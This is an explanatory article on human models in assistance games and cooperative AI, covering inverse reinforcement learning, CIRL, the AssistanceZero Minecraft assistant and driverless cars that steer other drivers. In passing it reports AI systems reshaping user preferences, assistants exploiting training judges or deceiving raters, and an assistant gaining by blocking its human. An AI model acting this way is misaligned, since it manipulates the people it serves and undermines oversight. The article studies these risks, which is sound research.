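# Human Models in Assistance Games and Cooperative AI: How the Same Predictions Serve Helping and Steering

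## How a model of a person is used to help and to steer

An AI system that works with people usually contains a human model, meaning any component that predicts what a person will do, judge or feel. A programmer may write it as a formula for how customers choose, or a neural network may learn it from records of behaviour. Navigation software uses one to predict where a driver is going. Assistance research, the branch of AI that tries to build systems that pursue whatever their user wants, depends on human models more than most other branches do, because nobody can write down everything a user wants and the system has to infer it from what the user does.

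A system can also use these predictions to steer a person. If it can forecast how the person will respond to each of its possible actions, it can pick the action whose predicted response it scores highest. Steering here means choosing an action because of its predicted effect on what a person does, believes or wants. The term is neutral and applies to both a doctor who describes the risks of smoking and a con artist. Manipulation is objectionable steering, and people disagree about where it begins.

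### Reading wishes off behaviour

Most of the formal work starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting over time. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A policy specifies, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

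Normally an engineer supplies the reward function and a computer finds the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for optimal behaviour and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes every policy equally good. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

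People are also not optimal. A driver misses a turn, and an algorithm that assumes perfection has to explain the missed turn as a wish. The usual fix is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b)), where the sum runs over all options b

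V(a) is the value of option a to the person, and β is their rationality. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best option.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential rule to whole routes through a city. They collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They then found the weights on those counts that made the recorded routes most probable. On trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain is modest, but unlike the fastest-route model, theirs gives a probability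 for every route, so it can also be used to infer a driver's likely destination from the part of the route already driven.

One choice of drink is enough to show how. Suppose a person values tea 1 unit above coffee and has rationality 1. The rule gives P(tea) = e / (e + 1) = 0.73. Now suppose an observer knows the rule but not the taste, and starts out evenly split between "prefers tea by 1" and "prefers coffee by 1". The person takes tea. The first hypothesis gave that event a probability of 0.73 and the second gave it 0.27, so by Bayes' rule the observer's belief in the first becomes

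(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second cup of tea takes it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why inferring a person's reward from their behavior, as inverse reinforcement learning does, is not enough to help them. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, infers the reward and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This problem is easy to fix. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a robot is trying to learn will act differently, for example by explaining the steps or showing the robot where the spare coffee is.

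Their alternative is a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most people now call an assistance game. At each step, a human and a robot both see the state s, take actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The preference parameter θ represents what the person wants. It is drawn at the start from a distribution both players know, but only the human sees its value, so the robot has to maximize the reward without knowing θ.

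Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can therefore increase its expected reward by improving that belief. In the drinks example, suppose the robot fetches one drink and receives a reward of 1 if it is the drink the person prefers and 0 otherwise. At even odds, a guess has an expected reward of 0.5. After the robot has watched the person choose tea once, fetching tea has an expected reward of 0.73. If the robot asks first and the answer is reliable, the expected reward is 1 minus the nuisance of the question, so asking is better whenever the nuisance is less than 0.27. A robot that was certain of θ would gain nothing by asking, so it would not ask. This behavior follows from maximizing expected reward and does not have to be programmed separately.

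The human has a matching reason to teach, and the same paper illustrates it with paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. But the robot would take that as a sign of a real preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. The human is choosing an action for its effect on the robot's beliefs, which is an unobjectionable form of steering with the roles reversed.

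Solving these games is hard. Most early work used tiny grid worlds, until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) moved to a much larger building task in Minecraft. Theory has advanced more slowly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version in which each round has one human action and one reply from the assistant, and gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the human and assistant together earn on average at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

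Both versions share a restriction that matters a good deal for steering. In the original game θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is settled before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can move it. The robot may change what the person does and what they know. It cannot change what they want, because the mathematics leaves no room for it. (Later work drops the assumption and lets the AI's actions alter the reward itself.)

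### Three uses of one prediction

In an assistance game the robot is, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) puts it, an active player rather than a passive observer. Give the AI in the drinks example something to do, then, and let it lay out the menu. Suppose that putting coffee at the top in large type adds 1.5 to coffee's pull. The person still values tea 1 unit above coffee and still has rationality 1. The rule now gives

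P(coffee) = e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^1) = 0.62

where the plain menu gave 0.27. The AI learned nothing new about the person and altered nothing in its model. It tried different values of an input that it happens to control.

Write a for the person's choice, x for what the AI shows them, b for something the AI prepares out of their sight, and U for whatever the AI is scored on. The model is P(a | θ, x), the probability of each choice given the person's tastes and the menu. It has three uses:

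- **Inference:** compute P(θ | a, x), which is proportional to P(a | θ, x) · P(θ).
- **Anticipation:** choose b to maximize Σ P(a | θ, x) · U(a, b), summing over the person's choices a.
- **Steering:** choose x to maximize Σ P(a | θ, x) · U(a, x), again summing over a.

Inference uses Bayes' rule to work back from a person's choices to their tastes. Anticipation predicts a choice and prepares for it, as when a kitchen fills the kettle because tea is the likelier order. Steering also uses the prediction. It differs formally from anticipation only in that the thing being chosen, x, is an input to the prediction, whereas filling the kettle is not. All three use the same function, P(a | θ, x), so an engineer who has built it for inference needs only an objective and control over x to steer.

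Leaving x out of the model would make it useless for steering, but would also make its inferences less accurate. Suppose the person orders coffee from the menu that promotes coffee. An observer who ignores the layout raises the probability that the person prefers coffee from 0.5 to 0.73. One who allows for the layout raises it only to 0.60, because a tea drinker would often have ordered coffee from that menu too. To infer preferences accurately, the observer has to know what influences people's choices, and steering requires the same knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suggested that machine learning systems may already ignore this influence when they show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products.

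Real applications are not always easy to classify as anticipation or steering. Ziebart and colleagues proposed using their driver model to turn on the heating at home before the driver arrives, which is anticipation, and to warn drivers about traffic ahead without asking where they were going. The warning is steering if the system issues it because the driver will then probably take another road, though hardly anyone would object to that. The classification depends on why the system selected the action, and an outsider who sees only the warning may not be able to tell.

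Steering can also be the most useful thing an assistant does. An assistant confident that the person preferred tea would put tea at the top of the menu. This would raise P(tea) from 0.73 to 0.92, so the person would get the wrong drink 8 times in 100 instead of 27. A café owner who makes more profit on coffee would run the same calculation with a different U.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot can help people who are still learning what they like. Someone rearranging their desk is experimenting, and a robot that treats each arrangement as a settled preference will learn the wrong thing. In the paper's model, the person asks for an option, the robot may substitute another, and only the person experiences how good it was. With simulated people, the best policies the researchers found had the robot first try options on the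 person's behalf, then stop intervening and observe what the person asked for, then settle on the apparent favourite. The first step helps by changing what the person believes about the options. Policies designed for people who already knew their tastes left it out. The paper also proves that always supplying the most frequently requested option, which works well for someone who knows their tastes, can leave a learner permanently stuck with a worse one.

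### Why behaviour cannot separate a taste from a bias

Nothing in the person's behaviour supports the assumption, used in the example so far, that the menu layout adds to coffee's "pull" and not to its value. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how serious this problem is.

They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wishes into behaviour, with all its biases and lapses, so that p(R) is the person's policy. They then grant the observer more than any real system will ever have, namely perfect knowledge of that policy. The observer can predict what the person would do in every situation and has nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes a line: use the planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Three extreme pairs all fit any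 given person perfectly:

- The person is fully rational and wants exactly what they do, at every moment.
- The person wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and fails every single time.

This is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found. More evidence can help an observer who knows the person's planner, meaning how the person turns wishes into choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that when choices follow a Boltzmann (exponential) rule, watching the same person in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not know the planner and cannot learn it from any amount of behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the same difficulty in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that every method needs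 a model of how preferences produce behaviour and that the true relationship is very complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation that fits favours the wrong answers. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of reward and planner. The three extreme pairs are about as short as any pair that fits can be. A realistic pair has to record the size of every bias, including details such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic pairs are longer and support this with qualitative arguments, while their proofs for the rest assume a "reasonable" programming language. But one result hardly depends on the conjecture. Flipping the sign of both reward and planner leaves the predictions the same and adds almost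 nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposites.

Two accounts could explain why the menu's layout changes what people order. In one, large type distracts people into ordering coffee they value no more than before. In the other, people enjoy a drink more when it is featured, so featured coffee is worth 1.5 to them and tea is worth 1.

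| Account of the layout effect | P(coffee), plain menu | P(coffee), coffee featured | Expected value to the person, plain menu | Expected value, coffee featured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Taste | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

The two accounts make exactly the same predictions. An assistant that sincerely maximized the person's reward would avoid the layout if the first account were true and adopt it if the second were. Even a very accurate human model therefore can't show whether featuring coffee exploits a weakness or satisfies a preference.

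People constantly judge what others want and how rationally they pursue it, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't be learned from observation alone. A designer would have to build in some of these assumptions, but choosing them is difficult because judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people's accounts of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Examining a person's internal reasoning might help, since different motives can produce the same action. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet either because she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or because she wants Bob to win and has judged from his manner that he will. If Alice is human, though,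 someone would still have to specify what the patterns in her brain represent.

Suppose the assumptions are in place and the AI has the right reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann then say that an action overrides a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where what they go on to do scores badly by the person's own reward function. By this test, featuring coffee overrides the person's preferences on the bias account but not on the taste account. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the test has no natural zero, so an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. An AI that serves an imperfectly rational person also has a standing reason to take decisions away from them. For example, the assistant that put tea at the top of the menu got the person the right drink 92% of the time, and it could have reached 100% by removing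 coffee from the menu.

### Russell's warning

Stuart Russell, who co-authored both the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning and the original assistance game paper, raised a further problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. A machine might set out to change what people want "to make the preferences easier to satisfy." A system that scores points for satisfying preferences can raise its score either by finding out what people want and providing it or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

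Russell's main example is the software that selects posts on social media, which is typically designed to maximize the chance that a user clicks. He argues that this software does better by changing users so that they become more predictable than by learning what each user likes, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. The drinks example supports the first claim. Suppose an app offers one drink and scores a point when the person would have chosen that drink anyway. If the person values tea 1 unit more than coffee, the app's best guess is right 73% of the time. If the app can widen the gap to 3 units, in favour of either drink, it will be right 95% of the time.

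That establishes an incentive, but not that any real recommender has acted on it. To do so, the software would need enough influence over its users and a training process that rewards the long-run effects of that influence. Russell writes as though the matter were settled, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the claim bold and surprising and asked what supports it. Even if Russell is wrong about what has happened, the incentive is enough reason for a designer to worry.

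Russell thinks that forbidding machines to have any effect on preferences would not work, because a useful household robot changes its owner's experiences, and experiences change what people want. He suggests that machines learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable. Travelling widely might be one, since nobody knows in advance how it will change their preferences. He also distinguishes preference change from preference update, in which a person who was unsure learns more about what they liked all along. Chan and colleagues' desk owner is updating, whereas someone led by an app to want whatever it can most easily supply has had their preferences changed. Both may say they are happy with the result, and an AI that observes only their choices would need one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions to tell the two cases apart.

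## A Minecraft assistant that plans around its user

*AssistanceZero*, from a Berkeley group that includes Russell, describes the most developed assistance game so far. Its assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. It uses a human model as intended, predicting what the builder will do next and planning its own moves around those predictions.

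### The building game

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things out of cubes. The experiments used a simplified version with an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The human and the assistant can each move, place a block or break one. At the start, the computer picks a house at random from a collection that people built in an earlier study and shows it to the human as a transparent blueprint. The blueprint is θ, and the assistant never sees it. Both players gain 1 point for an action that reduces the number of single-block changes still needed to match the blueprint, and lose 1 point for an action that increases it.

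More than 10^400 blueprints are possible, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. No program could list all the blueprints and rule them out one by one. But houses are fairly regular, and some kinds of help need little information. Once the human has outlined the foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard "model-free" reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to high scores and does not predict what will happen. The assistant they trained this way, alongside a simulated human, built nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared score also changed with the human's moves, so the easiest thing to learn was to leave the blocks alone. After a lot of tuning, the best version built 7% of the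 house.

Part of that tuning was a small change to the score, so that it counted only the blocks the assistant placed. The researchers point out in a footnote that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Planning over predictions

Their own algorithm separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which means trying out sequences of moves in simulation. A chess program knows the rules and knows what counts as winning. The Minecraft assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what the house should look like, so its network has to predict both. From the history of play, the network produces four things:

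- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total score still to come
- for every position in the grid, the probability of each block type in the blueprint
- a probability for each action the human might take next

The search picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predictions, works out what the world would then look like and estimates the points by averaging over blueprints:

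expected points = Σ p(θ | history) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where the sum runs over all blueprints θ

It then continues from the new position. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that an empty space should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of stone were 40%, the same move would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

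Each simulated human move depends on what the assistant did before it, so the search ranks the assistant's actions partly by the human's predicted reactions, which is steering. If starting on the roof would lead the human to finish the walls, and the house would be built faster as a result, the search will favour starting on the roof. Few people would object, because the points come from the human's own blueprint.

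In the test that PPO had failed, the simulated human working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block changes. With the planning assistant, the pair completed 80%, the human made 158 changes, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

### Eight models of a builder

All of this training needs a simulated human, and the researchers compared eight. Two chose actions based on reward. One of these used AlphaZero to play as well as possible, and the other used a form of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three learned to imitate people from recordings of 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half of them with an experienced player helping. The last three used piKL, which adds a tree search to an imitation model to favour moves that are both humanlike and useful.

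The table shows the two reward-based models and the best imitation and piKL models. Prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action a real person took.

| Builder | Prediction error | House complete after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero (rational) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
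| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-based models produced the worst.

The reward-based builders work much too fast and predict people very poorly. If the errors are in natural logarithms, guessing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions would score about 9.9, which is better than the PPO model's score. A likely reason is that the reward barely constrains the order of work. Dozens of next blocks may be equally correct, and a person picks among them by habit.

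The imitation model predicted the next action best but didn't produce the best assistants. Its small errors accumulate, and it falls well behind real people. The piKL model predicts the next action slightly less well but keeps pace with people until the house is finished. So more accurate prediction did lead to better assistants, when accuracy is measured over the whole task and not just the next action.

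### Tests with people

The researchers then compared their planning assistant, which was trained with a piKL builder, with two assistants that learned by imitation. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint, and took that action itself when its confidence was high, much as code-completion tools finish a programmer's line. The other was trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant. The piKL builder needed 245 block changes when working alone. The imitators saved it about five, and the planning assistant saved it about 65. But the expert recordings covered only nine sessions, and a larger collection might have produced a better imitator.

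The human study was small, with sixteen participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then once alone, once with the expert-trained imitator, once with the planning assistant and once with an expert human. The order of the last four varied between participants, who did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitator 1.7, the planning assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with the planning assistant than alone.

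There is similar evidence for chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model and varied only the simulated user that each copy practised with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant that practised with the role-player won 51% of comparisons with its untrained self, which was not a measurable improvement, while the one that practised with the model of real users won 58%. Role-players tend to be too cooperative and to write too tidily. Using a larger role-player did not clearly help, but using a larger model of real users did. On a benchmark of real requests, the realistic simulator's advantage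 was greatest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the user's reactions probably matter less.

### Acting to teach

In one of the videos accompanying *AssistanceZero*, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. When the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant treats that action as information about the whole wall and helps remove the others. Researchers call it pragmatic-pedagogic play when the human chooses actions in order to teach and the AI interprets them as teaching.

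*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* works through a small example that starts with two stacked blocks. The human wants either a low shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The human adds a block, then the robot adds the last one.

A "literal" robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the low shape has to put a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape could equally well start with either block. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

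b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2 this is 0.33, so the robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot also finishes the tall shape. So whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape can't get it, whatever they do. In this sense the robot is not corrigible, meaning that the person can't correct it.

A pragmatic robot predicts what a person would do if they knew they were dealing with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. That person would start on top if they wanted the tall shape, because that rules out the low shape, and would have to start at the side if they wanted the low one. Because each goal leads to a different first move, the pragmatic robot can infer which shape to build from one block, whatever it believed at first.

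The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution when the players are perfectly rational, every goal has its own distinguishing actions, and the human gives up nothing by taking them. The last condition fails in the paperclip example, where the human gave up 0.02 to send a clearer signal. Minecraft fails the second condition because it has about 20,000 actions for more than 10^400 blueprints, too few for every goal to have its own.

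The paper argues that when people aren't teaching, a pragmatic robot responds more to what they do, whether or not its model of them is right, and so leaves them with more control. That is true in the example, but people have to know how to use that control. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, and everyone builds as if alone. Half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side and get the low one. The pragmatic robot then builds the right shape for 60% of people, while the literal robot, which always builds the tall one, is right for 80%.

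### The argument that deception does not pay

Many chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training may therefore reinforce answers that fool the raters. *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as a way to remove this incentive to deceive, because the score depends on θ rather than on anyone's opinion of the result. An assistant that convinced the builder that a misplaced wall was correct would gain nothing, since the score compares the wall with the blueprint.

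The experiments don't test this claim. The researchers did not train an RLHF assistant, because more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are movements, and a rater could hardly judge whether one step left was better than one step up. They also sketch a version for language models, in which a written task description replaces the blueprint, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, the assistant's work could instead be judged with tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

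Suh and colleagues' chatbot training is close to this design, since their judges see the user's underlying intent and the assistant does not. They used different judges for their benchmark because an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of the judge used in training. Under such a scheme, the assistant can still raise its score by fooling the judge, though no longer by fooling the user. Even a perfect score would not rule out every kind of concealment, since researchers have constructed a game in which an assistant serves the true reward by hiding information.

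The argument also requires that the assistant cannot alter θ, as with the "static reward parameters" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. This is true in Minecraft because the blueprint is a file that nothing the assistant builds can change. But people who design a house as they go may change their minds when they see what the assistant has built. Suppose the owner plans a pitched roof, the assistant builds a flat one because flat roofs are easier, and the owner decides they like it. If the score is based on the new preference, the assistant gets a full score for changing the owner's mind, without having lied. If the score is based on the original preference, the assistant should tear down a roof the owner likes.

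The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved relies on a similar restriction, that the sequence of wishes is fixed before play, and they also show that the guarantee fails without such a restriction. Suppose a human wants tea, coffee or water each time but can only nod or wave, and the assistant scores 1 for bringing the right drink. For any sequence of wishes, the pair could have been right at least two thirds of the time by ignoring the rarest wish and giving each of the others its own signal.

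An adversary might instead choose each wish based on how the pair have played so far. A wish gets through more than half the time only if the assistant interprets some signal as that wish more than half the time. With two signals, this can hold for at most two wishes. The adversary can therefore always choose a wish that gets through at most half the time, and the pair fall short by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round, however long they practise.

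This adversary picks wishes to make the assistant fail. Russell was concerned about an assistant that changes people's wishes so that it can succeed, so the theorem isn't evidence that assistants would manipulate people. But the measure of success wouldn't detect manipulation if it happened, because it compares the players with what the best fixed policies would have earned on the same sequence of wishes, regardless of where that sequence came from.

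### Whether training produces the reasoning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked on assistance games, likes the framework but doubts that it solves the problem for systems built by deep learning. Training searches a vast number of possible programs for one that performs well on the training examples, and many would. Some keep track of what the user might want and narrow it down by watching the user, as the theory prescribes, while others behave the same way on those examples for different reasons and may behave differently elsewhere. Setting up training as an assistance game does not determine which kind of program it produces. Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

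The Minecraft assistant plans explicitly, but this planning makes little difference once training is over. The assistant built 27.0% of the house with search, and 27.3% when the researchers switched search off and let the network choose actions directly. They ran this test to check that extra computation during play did not explain the advantage over PPO. The result also means that the finished assistant can run without averaging over blueprints, leaving only a trained network of the kind that worries Shah.

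Some evidence suggests that the network keeps track of the user's goal. In a separate test, a version without memory of earlier moves contributed roughly nothing to the house, compared with 25% for the full version. This is consistent with the network gradually inferring what the human is building, though it could be using its memory in other ways. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would behave with a very different kind of goal.

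## A driverless car that changes how other drivers behave

The Minecraft assistant shared a score with its builder, so a reaction that helped the assistant usually helped the builder too. Drivers on a motorway have no shared score, and a driver who wants to change lanes has a different goal from the one who would have to brake for them. A driverless car that plans around other people's reactions is steering people who did not ask for its help.

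### The robot that stops

A robot designed to avoid steering anyone, by predicting where people will go and keeping out of their way, can get stuck in a crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines this failure, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Once the crowd is dense enough, every route forward crosses someone's predicted path, so the planner rates all of them unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, although a usable route typically exists.

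Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty about where people will walk has little to do with why robots get stuck in crowds. Earlier fixes had aimed for more precise predictions, so that the robot would have less of the floor to avoid. But suppose a row of people is walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even if the robot knows exactly where each person would walk if it were not there, it has no gap to aim for. People get through crowds because everyone gives way a little, so Trautman and Krause built a model that predicts the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together. The robot can then plan a route that opens up when two people each shift half a step. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, the model did about as well as the pedestrians or better.

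Driverless cars had a milder form of the same problem. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the cars of the time as overly defensive. They waited for the other driver to pass before merging, and at junctions they stayed stopped, unable to signal other drivers to go first.

### Planning through another driver's response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave the car a model of how a driver would respond to it. They first learned a driver's reward function from driving recorded in a simulator, using the same method that Ziebart and colleagues had used for taxi routes. The reward function weighted features such as speed, distance from the edge of the road and closeness to other cars.

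The thesis sets out how the car plans with this model. Write u_R for the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, u_H for the driver's, and R_R and R_H for the rewards each collects. In principle this is a game in which each side reasons about the other. Such games are too hard to solve in traffic, and people don't solve them while driving anyway. Sadigh assumes instead that the driver can tell where the car is heading for the next few moments and picks the best reply:

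u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)

The car then picks the plan that scores best once the driver has replied:

u_R\* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

One optimization sits inside the other, and the car works through them in a loop:

1. Take a candidate plan u_R.
2. Solve the driver's problem to find the reply u_H\*.
3. Work out how the car's score would change if the plan changed slightly: dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (du_H\*/du_R).
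4. Adjust the plan in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops improving.
5. Carry out the first moment of the plan, look at the road again and start over.

The difficult quantity is du_H\*/du_R, the amount by which the driver's best reply shifts when the car's plan does. At the best reply the driver cannot do any better, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This must stay true as the car's plan changes, and differentiating it gives

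du_H\*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

A made-up example with one number for each side shows what this does. Let r be how far the car has edged into the driver's lane, from 0 to 1, and h the driver's speed in miles per hour. The driver would like to do 60, but would rather do 40 behind a car that has pulled in:

R_H = −(h − 60)² − r(h − 40)²

The driver's best reply is h\* = (60 + 40r)/(1 + r), which is 60 mph when the car stays out, 56 mph when it is a quarter of the way in and 50 mph when it is fully in. The slope at r = 0 is −20, so edging in by a twentieth of a lane slows the driver by about 1 mph, which helps if the car needs a gap. A car programmed as if drivers never react would set the slope to zero. Its calculation would include the risk of edging in but not the benefit, so it would stay where it was.

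### Tactics that nobody programmed

In the baseline version, the car earned points for driving fast and avoiding collisions, much as the human model did. The researchers then added points or penalties for a particular effect on the other driver. When the car lost points for the other driver's speed, it pulled in front to make the driver brake. When it gained points for the driver moving sideways, it straddled two lanes and left the third free. At a crossing, where it gained points if the driver went first, it backed up slightly.

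The researchers chose these effects, and the planner produced only the tactics. But Sadigh and colleagues also report that the car merged in front of people to reach its own goal faster, so slowing the other driver was just a means to that goal. Reversing at the crossing is the more surprising tactic, because it looks like a courtesy signal and the program contained no signals. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, told Nextgov, in *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), that the car had carried its model of human behaviour over from the highway, where it would not have backed up.

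Ten people with driving licences then shared a simulated road with the car, using a steering wheel and pedals. They drove slower when the car planned to slow them down, and moved left or right as the added term favoured. At the crossing, more of them went first when the car planned for that. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Each test used more than a hundred observations, but they all came from the same ten people, and Sadigh notes that real drivers did not follow the model exactly. The simulator never had more than one human driver at a time. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) extended the work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* and found that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

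When the other driver brakes, only the car benefits, by driving more efficiently. That driver would notice the car pulling in but couldn't tell whether it did so to make them brake.

### Nudging drivers to see who is paying attention

The first car used the same weights for every driver, although some brake for a merging car, some speed up and some are looking at their phones. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), the same researchers had the car find out which sort of driver it was dealing with. The car keeps a probability for each type of driver and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing how the driver reacts. Its score includes the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

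H = −Σ P(type) · log P(type)

Suppose that attentive drivers slow down 90% of the time when a driverless car edges into their lane, and distracted drivers 20% of the time. A car that starts with even odds on the driver's type and edges over will raise its probability that the driver is attentive to 0.82 if the driver slows, and lower it to 0.11 if not. On average, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.60 bits. If the car stays in its own lane, both types will probably drive on as before, and it will learn very little.

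The planner edged into people's lanes, braked in front of them and inched into crossings. The researchers tested it with eight drivers aged 21 to 26, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. Averaged over cars that nudged and cars that only observed, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The nudging car was significantly more accurate than the observing car with both groups. The score still penalized collisions, so when a driver turned out to be distracted, the car backed off, for example by returning to its own lane.

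An assistance-game robot also gives up something to learn about a person, but it can do so by asking questions the person is free not to answer, whereas a driver has to respond to a car that is coming into their lane. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether people accept such probing. They also say a few nudges might make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change the trait the car is trying to measure. Their model leaves this out because it holds the driver's type fixed.

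Some probes do help the driver. In one simulation in Sadigh's thesis, a car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether a driver wanted to merge. The driver merged sooner than with a car that only watched, even though the probing car received no reward for helping.

### What a ban would have to allow

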